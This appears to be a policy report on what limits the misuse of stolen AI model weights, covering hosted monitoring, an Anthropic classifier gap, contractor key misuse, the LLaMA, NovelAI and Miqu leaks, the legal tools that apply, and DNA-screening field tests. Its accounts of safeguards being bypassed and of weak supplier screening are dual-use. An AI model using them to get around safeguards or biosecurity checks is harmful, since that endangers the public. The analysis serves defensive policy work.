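| Russian espionage | Plans, commands and software passing through Claude | Only traces on victims' and other outside systems |
| Attacks with a customer's key | Pattern across many stored requests | No key needed, and no records outside the thief's control |

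These cases also show that hosted monitoring can be slow. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation it describes, but by then the ShinyHunters suspects had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. Nobody knows how many operations Anthropic missed.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Fable or the Mythos models. This is weaker evidence for Fable's safeguards than it sounds, because Fable was available for only about two of the nine months the cases cover, and the attackers were already doing serious damage with older models.

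### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's good record on biological jailbreaks had a large gap that the company didn't know about. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers, so the contractors didn't need a jailbreak. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

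The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so no warnings reached a reviewer. Anthropic did check for missing safeguards by regularly sending identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's, Google's and its own systems to make sure that all three blocked the same content. But it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

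Anthropic also left it to outside vendors to vet the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic scientific training. Anthropic now thinks such a person could probably have been hired.

After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors hired to send dangerous requests as tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

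Anthropic could do this only because the setting had erased the warnings but not the transcripts, which the company could search again with a newer model. If someone stole the weights and ran the model on their own computers, Anthropic would have no transcripts of those conversations to search.

The review is reassuring but not conclusive. People read only 92 conversations, so the result depends heavily on Sonnet 5, which may have missed a well-disguised question. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But a patient person could spread a project over many short conversations, and the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have other unknown gaps of this kind.

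Outsiders can't tell whether other developers do better. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

The gap is poor evidence of what would happen after a theft, even though tens of thousands of people had a strong model without biological classifiers and no known disaster followed. The contractors were paid workers who had gone through a vendor, and they were using Anthropic's systems, which kept their conversations. Few people planning a serious crime would choose those conditions if they could have a private copy.

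### Cancelling a key and recalling a model

Another incident on the same platforms shows how a stolen key differs from stolen weights. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its models. The key worked on models outside the contractors' assigned tasks. For roughly two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological content.

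Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. The contractors had not reached the weights or any customer data. Thezvi notes that the company could also review the logs of what the contractors had done.

The 90 minutes measure only how fast Anthropic responded once it knew about the access. The contractors' route to the models had been open for several weeks before an outside tip exposed it. Once Anthropic knew, it could cut off access by disabling the key, which would not have worked against copied weights.

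Even after cancelling a key, Anthropic cannot take back answers the contractors have already received. Thezvi's main worry was that someone could have used the access for distillation.

A developer can also withdraw a whole model. On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using them. The order followed the Amazon researchers' report and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

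This was a crude measure that cut off a great many harmless users, but it worked because every user depended on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Anyone with a stolen copy of the model could have kept using it for all 19 days.

Anthropic wrote in June that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were prioritizing this.

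## Leaks, takedowns and prosecutions

Once someone else has the weights, a developer can't cut off their access by canceling a key or suspending the model. It can still ask websites to delete copies, sue businesses that use them, and help the police find the thief. These are external defenses, because each needs the cooperation of a website, a court or a prosecutor. Takedowns have done little to contain leaked models, and the law has worked best against people the authorities could identify and arrest.

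### Three models that got out

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. In October 2022, days after the company launched its image generator, someone broke into its code repositories and copied the software and the weights. The files soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it to one another.

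The NovelAI case fits the definition of weight theft, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case by the end of 2025. This may be because the report covers general-purpose AI, and NovelAI's model only generated images.

The model was a retrained version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, so people already had software that could run it. They also merged NovelAI's weights with those of other image models. The simplest merge is a weighted average, calculated for every number in the file:

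new weight = *a* × (NovelAI's weight) + (1 − *a*) × (other model's weight)

A model made by merging NovelAI's leaked model with another can keep much of NovelAI's drawing style, but its file doesn't match the stolen one. A website that tried to block the leak by comparing uploads with the stolen file, as Anthropic compares uploads with known abuse images, would let the merged model through.

A thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a copyright complaint that NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, sent to Google on November 12, 2022, about five weeks after NovelAI's weights leaked. Such a complaint can remove a page from Google's search results but not from the web. The person who started the thread thought the complaint might affect Anything V3.0, a popular anime model that many users believed came partly from NovelAI's weights. Someone replied that Anlatan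 had sent no complaint about that model.

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked without a break-in. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered it to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the anonymous message board 4chan a week later. The link led to all four models, which had between 7 and 65 billion weights. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had the smallest one running by March 4. It used about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end gaming card could supply.

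Users put copies of the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. Meta (2023) wrote to GitHub on March 20 about material that hosted the model or helped people download it. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories because so many users had duplicated the project in question.

But by then the weights had been on BitTorrent for 17 days. A programmer had released llama.cpp, free software that could run the model on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 retraining the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. Not all of this work depended on the leak, because many researchers had Meta's permission to use the model. In June, two US senators complained that Meta's vetting seemed minimal and that anyone could now use LLaMA "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).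 A month later, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The LLaMA leak is better evidence about how fast weights spread than about what happens to safeguards. Meta had released LLaMA as a research model with little or no refusal training, so users had few safeguards to remove.

The third model, Miqu, appeared online in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The leaked file was a compressed, watermarked version of an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. After it spread through 4chan, users found that it matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most of their tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder.

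Compression made Miqu easier to share. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but about 44 at five bits. Within days, users had converted the file back into a format they could retrain and begun merging it with other models. Mistral made no serious public effort to remove the leaked file. Mensch left a comment on the download page suggesting that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

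### Break-ins in 2025 and 2026

The more recent publicly known break-ins seem to have involved code instead of weights. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development kit and said its core systems were unaffected. Amir's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026) reports that four months later someone was selling code that looked much like the material stolen in May. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, discovered an intrusion in November 2025 and said it mainly exposed outdated source code (company statement in Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*).

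In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks also came through people outside the developer, but those people had the weights, while most of Anthropic's partners could only send requests to a hosted model.

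The lack of a known theft of frontier model weights is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies don't always disclose break-ins. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's AI designs, though not from the systems that held the models' code. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The break-in became public the next year, when a newspaper reported it.

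### Whether Anthropic could shut down a shared copy

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that a thief was unlikely to make a stolen Claude widely available without the company noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic redacted a footnote to this argument, so it may have plans that outsiders can't assess.

Noticing a leak would probably be the easiest step for a developer. If a stolen model is advertised widely enough for strangers to find it, its developer can easily find it too. NovelAI, Meta and Mistral all learned of their leaks within days because people were discussing the models on public websites.

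Stolen weights shared over BitTorrent would be much harder to take down than a file on a website. A takedown notice works on a website because one company controls the server. BitTorrent has no such server, and anyone who has finished downloading the file can keep supplying it to others. Even if every website complied with takedown notices, any of those people could post the file again under a new name.

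A takedown has to happen while very few people have the file, because any of them could repost it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with a copy has a 1% chance of reposting it after a takedown. The chance that nobody reposts it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if 10 people have it, and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, if 1,000 people do. Meta sent its letter to GitHub more than two weeks after members of the public had begun running LLaMA at home.

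Anthropic would have some advantages that Meta lacked. A frontier model may be a terabyte or larger, and a terabyte takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. The smallest LLaMA, at roughly 14 gigabytes, takes less than 20 minutes. Few people own enough chips to run a terabyte model, so most would have to rent them or pay someone else for access. That gives Anthropic more companies to contact, though a company that rents out chips doesn't necessarily know what its customers run on them. Compression would also reduce these advantages, as it did with Miqu.

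The earlier owners also had less reason to fight the leaks. Meta wanted outside researchers to use LLaMA, and Mensch treated Miqu almost as a joke. If someone leaked an Anthropic model that could help build biological weapons, the company would presumably try much harder to suppress it, probably with government help. Large websites would have strong reasons to cooperate, but nobody has tested how much such an effort would achieve.

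A determined effort would most likely make the model harder to find and more expensive to use, but would not eliminate it. In the invented example, 100 people tried to use the stolen model and 40 succeeded. If takedowns kept the model from 40 of those 100 people, the external check would still stop 60% of the rest, and 24 would succeed instead of 40. Takedowns would tend to keep out the least skilled people, the group Anthropic worries about most in its analysis of known biological weapons. A patient attacker with some technical friends would probably still find a copy.

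If a thief keeps the weights private, there is no download page for Anthropic to take down and no public discussion among users. A thief might instead sell access to a few dozen trusted customers. The outside firms that search criminal forums on Anthropic's behalf might or might not find such a sale.

### What each law reaches

US law matters most here because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies.

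| Legal tool | Acts against | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | Websites that host or link to copies | File sharing between individuals |
| Trade-secret lawsuit | Businesses that use or sell the model | Anonymous users |
| Prosecution for theft or hacking | The thief | People who already have copies |
| Sanctions | Foreign companies and buyers | Those who don't need US banks or trade |
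| Export controls | Anyone who sends controlled weights abroad | Misuse inside the country |
| Weapons and computer-crime law | The person who misuses the model | Plans the police don't know about |

Copyright notices get material removed quickly because a website doesn't have to decide who is right. If it removes the material promptly, US law generally protects it from liability for what its users posted. The person who posted the material can object, and the site then normally restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. It is uncertain whether a developer would win, because US copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the numbers in a weights file.

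Trade-secret law suits weights better than copyright law does, because it protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whoever or whatever produced it. The owner can sue a business that knew, or should have known, that it was using a stolen secret. But trade-secret law has no quick notice procedure like copyright's, and information that anyone can download may stop being a secret. Meta and Mistral would also have had difficulty showing that they had protected their weights, because Meta had given LLaMA to researchers outside the company and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model behind Miqu "quite openly".

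These claims would be most useful against a company that sold access to a stolen model, because it would have premises, a bank account and customers it didn't want to lose. Someone running the model at home has much less to fear from a civil lawsuit, and the developer would first have to identify them.

### The Linwei Ding prosecution

Courts have not yet shown how they would treat someone who stole a frontier model's weights. The case of Linwei Ding is a useful comparison, although he took technical secrets about Google's AI infrastructure, not weights.

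Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking internal documents in the spring of 2022, according to Courthouse News. He copied text from them into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models.

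A jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The difference between the two crimes would also matter in a case over stolen weights, because economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the seven espionage counts, but left the theft convictions in place. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum sentences as 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

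On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction.

Other thieves have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area, got 46 months for one count of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice. Some of the files described technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. If a stolen model could help make weapons, a court might treat its weights more like Gong's files than Ding's, but nobody can know until a case arises.

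To convict Ding of stealing Google's secrets, prosecutors did not need to show that anyone had misused them. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. A prosecutor could therefore charge someone with stealing a model's weights even if the thief had not yet run or shared the model. Hacking laws would also apply if the thief had broken into the developer's computers. Those laws would be important if the thief wanted to give the model away, because the US trade-secret offense requires an intent to benefit someone economically.

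In other ways, Ding was unusually easy to prosecute. He worked for the victim, lived in the United States and put the documents in an account linked to himself. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, prosecutors first charged him almost two years after he began copying the documents, and he was sentenced more than four years after he began. A case this slow would probably come too late to stop a weapons project that needed a model's help for only a few months.

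Ding spent about a year gathering documents, which gave Google many chances to notice. A weight thief could be quicker, given RAND's contrast between scattered know-how and weights. Once past the protections on a weights file, the thief might need to copy only that file.

### Deterrence, and thieves out of reach

A prison sentence doesn't delete any copies. Its main value against later misuse is to discourage the next thief, and that depends on more than its length. In a simple model:

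expected punishment = (chance of identification) × (chance of arrest and conviction once identified) × (sentence)

Suppose a thief in the United States faces a 20% chance of being identified and then a 75% chance of being convicted. With a 10-year sentence, the expected punishment is 0.2 × 0.75 × 10, or 1.5 years. With a sentence like Ding's, it is about 55 days. If the thief works for a foreign intelligence service and never leaves home, the chance of arrest is close to zero, so the expected punishment is too, however long the sentence. These numbers are invented, and real thieves probably don't calculate so carefully, but the calculation shows why longer sentences can't make up for a failure to identify or arrest anyone.

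As far as the public knows, nobody has identified the people behind two of the three leaks. The person who posted LLaMA used an anonymous message board, and no publicly known prosecution followed that leak or the NovelAI break-in. Mistral traced Miqu to a customer, but it had given that customer a watermarked copy. If a hacker steals the developer's own copy, it won't necessarily have a watermark that points to a particular person.

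Governments have sometimes identified foreign hackers without being able to arrest them. Northeast Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* reports that US authorities charged seven people, imposed sanctions and offered a reward for information, and that Britain imposed matching sanctions. These measures make it riskier for the accused to travel or move money, but a trial normally requires their own government to hand them over, and a government that sponsored the theft has no reason to do so.

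In February 2026, the United States made its first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law, to sanction buyers of stolen trade secrets. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when thieves or their customers are overseas. The case resembles one kind of weight theft quite closely. Peter Williams, an employee of a US defense contractor, stole eight secret hacking tools between 2022 and 2025. The buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly offers such tools to customers including the Russian government, according to the US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

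The sanctions covered the broker, its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). They could discourage banks and other businesses from dealing with the broker. But they came after years of theft, and they can't take back what recipients learned about how the tools work.

In October 2026, the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). It did so even though it had failed to prove in court that Ding meant to help China's government. Sanctions give officials a way to act against businesses abroad when a criminal case covers only the person they arrested. A company that wants foreign customers or investors may take this threat seriously, but a weapons program that already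 operates in secret has less to lose.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls are one way to try to keep powerful models from foreign states. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that for the first time required licenses to export the weights of certain closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted those whose weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and would not enforce it in the meantime. It did not replace the licensing requirement for weights at that time.

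Older, more general US export controls can still apply to closed weights because they cover unpublished technology. An exporter may need a license to send almost anything abroad if it knows the recipient will use it for chemical or biological weapons. A company that deliberately supplied a weapons program with a model could face charges under these rules even if no control were written specifically for weights.

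A dedicated export control on model weights would do more to regulate honest companies than to stop thieves. Developers would need a license to place weights in a foreign data center, which could reduce the number of places where the weights might be stolen. That benefit comes before a theft, so it belongs with weight security. A thief who hacks into a developer and copies the weights abroad is already breaking the law and would ignore the license requirement.

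Export controls could still help prosecutors. Deliberate violations of US export controls carry up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for one count of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the thief wanted to benefit anyone economically. That might be a stronger deterrent for an insider who could be arrested, but it would not help with a hacker who stays abroad, out of reach of arrest.

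### Laws against the eventual crime

Someone who misuses a stolen model is subject to the same laws as someone who misuses any other model. US law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, and a separate law covers chemical weapons. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whether the intruder wrote the code alone, asked a hosted chatbot or used a stolen model.

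Some criminal laws also let police act before anyone is hurt. The biological weapons law covers attempts and conspiracies, as do many computer crime laws. Against a lone attacker who lives in a country with a functioning police force, these laws are a much more direct barrier than a lawsuit over who owns the weights.

When an attacker uses stolen weights, the police can't expect a warning from the developer. They have to learn about the plan from someone else, such as an acquaintance, an undercover officer or a company that receives a suspicious order. Deterrence is also uncertain for the worst crimes. Someone who expects to die in an attack, or who believes no one will trace it, may not care about a life sentence.

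Cyberattackers often live in a different country from their victims. The traces they leave on a victim's computers may lead only to a rented server or a stolen account, and even when investigators are confident who the attacker is, that person's government may refuse to cooperate.

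## Field tests of supplier checks

Someone can get instructions for a laboratory procedure from a stolen model, but they still need the materials, the equipment and the knowledge to use them. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders or report them to the police whether or not the model's weights have been stolen.

The best evidence on supplier checks comes from companies that make DNA to order. In the main published test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of a dangerous virus's genetic code to a customer with no laboratory. Screening software has improved since then, and the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, but the rules still don't cover privately funded buyers. A second barrier is the need for laboratory skill. Lack of skill stopped most novices in the largest trial so far, but that trial used AI models from mid-2025.

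### Why DNA orders are worth checking

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by mail. Most customers want it for ordinary work, such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. But a malicious buyer could use it to create a pathogen without starting from a live sample, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains.

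IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio helped write, draws on a comparison of DNA with more than 200 other points where someone could try to block a biological attack. None of the others looked as promising. A DNA order shows both who the customer is and what they want to make, unlike an order for pipettes, which could be for anything. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies worldwide make it in gene-length pieces. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

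### How a supplier checks an order

A supplier can check the sequence and the customer. To check the sequence, software compares it with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so US guidance from 2010 recommended comparing the resulting proteins as well. Under that guidance, an order needed a closer look if it matched a regulated organism better than any other, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group formed in 2009, have a human expert review each match. The expert can accept the order, refuse it, or ask for more checks on the customer.

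A match alone doesn't show that a customer intends harm, because many scientists have good reasons to study dangerous pathogens. The supplier therefore has to find out who is ordering. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent policies from several governments and standards bodies. It finds that they largely agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a worrying sequence, also confirm that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it.

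The customer check costs more than the sequence check, for which free software exists. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so human review would add between 7% and 20% to the price of a customer's first order, and AI-assisted review would add less than 2%. Suppliers compete on price, so one that skips the check can undercut those that screen their customers. A supplier that pays for screening also gets little of the benefit, because preventing an attack benefits everyone.

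### What suppliers did with test orders

In 2015, the research institute JCVI found that voluntary compliance with the US guidance was widespread among suppliers. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers by placing orders.

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) report asking 38 suppliers for pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and in some cases from the gene for ricin, a plant toxin. Law enforcement knew about the test. The buyer used a false name with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a nonprofit that had no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped, and only one of those asked for proof that a third party had authorized the purchase. That supplier asked because of the ricin order, and then sent the influenza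 pieces without comment.

The researchers expected the authorities to speak with each supplier afterward. Several weeks later, the researchers again ordered influenza pieces from eight American companies outside the IGSC, this time making the sequences easy to recognize. All eight shipped the pieces, and none asked for authorization, verified the buyer's identity or reported the attempt.

Several IGSC members among the 36 companies told the researchers that they had recognized the sequences but shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. Some added that they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they demanded authorization for legal products. Better software would not have changed those companies' decisions, but a law might have. For estimating what would stop an attacker, though, the companies' reasons matter less than the fact that they delivered the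 orders.

A buyer who received the DNA would still have to produce an infectious virus, which Edison and colleagues consider harder than the DNA work. They also think the 1918 virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because people have some immunity from related strains. The test left out Chinese suppliers, which by one estimate have about 40% of the world market, so the results don't show whether they are more or less careful than the suppliers tested.

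IFP says that people hotly debated the test's methods, but that several unpublished studies support its overall conclusion. IFP's coauthors worked on one of these with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) and reviewed the evidence from two others. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to place orders in 2024 and 2025, using varied customers and sequences, to see how each supplier checks the sequence and the buyer and how it follows up. The groups have kept the results of all three studies private so that attackers can't use them to find weak suppliers. This secrecy is sensible, but it means outsiders have to trust a summary by people who are campaigning for stricter rules.

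*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that two nonprofit projects, IBBIS and SecureDNA, have offered suppliers blinded pass-or-fail tests since October 2025. The tests cover only the sequence check, so a company that passes could still ship a flagged order to anyone who asked, as some companies did in 2023.

### Software that missed redesigned proteins

The other well-known test examined only the screening software. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but, at least in theory, it still does the same thing. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening programs would recognize harmful proteins altered this way, and thousands of the altered versions got through.

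The Microsoft-led team then worked with the software's makers to repair it. Four commercial DNA companies took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. GlobalSpec reports that the repaired programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

Some of that 3% might be harmless. All the altered sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows how the proteins would behave if they were made. IFP describes later experiments in which researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, and the proteins didn't reliably keep working. But the design tools in the study dated from about 2023, and newer ones may do better.

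Screening software can still be repaired this way after a theft, unlike the safeguards inside the stolen model. Its makers have reason to keep improving it, since Edison and colleagues warn that language models can already suggest ways to avoid screening.

The 97% figure measures how well a program recognizes dangerous sequences when a supplier runs it. The earlier test measured whether suppliers sent the DNA, so the 97% figure doesn't show that suppliers had fixed the problem from 2023.

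### How many suppliers have to screen

IFP argues that DNA screening is still useful when some suppliers don't do it. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected. An attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen might likewise decide not to risk an order.

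With the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, IFP's coauthors modeled an attacker who chooses a supplier, may or may not get caught, and may try again. A simplified version shows what drives the result. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *s* the share of dangerous orders that their screening catches, and *r* the chance that a blocked order ends the attempt, because the supplier reports the buyer to the police or the buyer gives up. If the attacker picks suppliers at random and keeps trying until one of these things happens, then:

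chance of getting the DNA = (1 − *cs*) / (1 − *cs*(1 − *r*))

The table uses invented values, with screening that catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of getting the DNA if half of blocked orders end the attempt | Chance if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |

Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 20% to 50% lowers the attacker's chance of success by 19 percentage points in the middle column, and raising it from 50% to 80% lowers it by another 27. IFP's fuller model has the same pattern, with patchy screening achieving almost nothing and the benefit rising quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers screen. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen.

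The response to a blocked order matters just as much, because an attacker can treat a refusal without consequences as a delay. LoJack worked because its signal brought the police, whereas none of the eight companies in the second round of the 2023 test reported anything. Better screening software also helps little when few suppliers screen. If 20% of suppliers do, raising detection from 90% to 97% increases the share of first orders blocked from 18% to 19.4%.

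The comparison with car theft also holds only if attackers don't know which suppliers screen, since an attacker who could identify one that doesn't would have no need to guess. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The new US policy may conflict with this advice, because researchers with federal grants will need to know which suppliers they are allowed to use.

### What the law requires

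On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen all but the shortest sequences with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run its own tests on suppliers, whereas the previous policy, from 2024, relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The rules will take full effect by October 2027.

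The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't approved. But 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy doesn't apply to machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines but doesn't require it.

Violating the policy can cost a researcher their funding immediately and bar them from federal money for up to five years. This is a strong threat to a university, but it doesn't deter someone who never had a grant. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The person most likely to misuse a stolen model at home probably isn't doing recognized research, so they wouldn't be counted in that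 25%. The policy would affect such a buyer only if suppliers screened everybody. Many might, because running two systems is awkward, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

According to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, older laws bar American suppliers from sending certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorized people, whoever is paying. The US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins did not cover the pieces in the 2023 test.

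Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap for private buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a proposal from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make every supplier selling to American customers screen its orders and undergo audits and simulated attacks. Large American DNA companies have endorsed such legislation, as did the scientists, technologists and former White House officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June. Until Congress acts, a future president could revise or withdraw the November policy. The policy also depends on NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time and no guaranteed funding for the work, as the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy pointed out.

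Europe is further from having rules in force. IFP wrote in June 2026 that the EU's Biotech Act, a package that mostly loosens regulation, includes DNA screening as one of its main security provisions. The United Kingdom has issued guidance for suppliers and in 2025 named mandatory screening a priority in its biological security strategy. IFP added that governments had not yet put such mandates into effect. It cites an analysis that estimated that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in benefits.

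France is an exception because it regulates some pieces of DNA from dangerous agents, with criminal penalties. Edison and colleagues report that after the French government publicized this rule in 2024, many more suppliers with French customers began using screening tools, including companies that had earlier turned down free ones. They don't give numbers, but the timing suggests that legal duties led suppliers to screen when appeals to responsibility had failed.

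National rules can also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers. IFP's coauthors heard of at least one case in which a German supplier started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

### Laboratory skill

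Someone who receives the DNA still has to do the laboratory work. After the 2010 guidance, some skeptics of DNA screening argued that this work was itself an important barrier because it requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily write down. Nobody operates this barrier, and stealing the weights doesn't remove it. But a model that teaches well could lower it, which makes it less secure than a supplier's check.

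*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, as they would be on a thief's server. The participants had to work out the experimental steps without instruction and choose the right materials from a stocked inventory.

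The main measure was whether participants could complete three tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference small enough to be chance.

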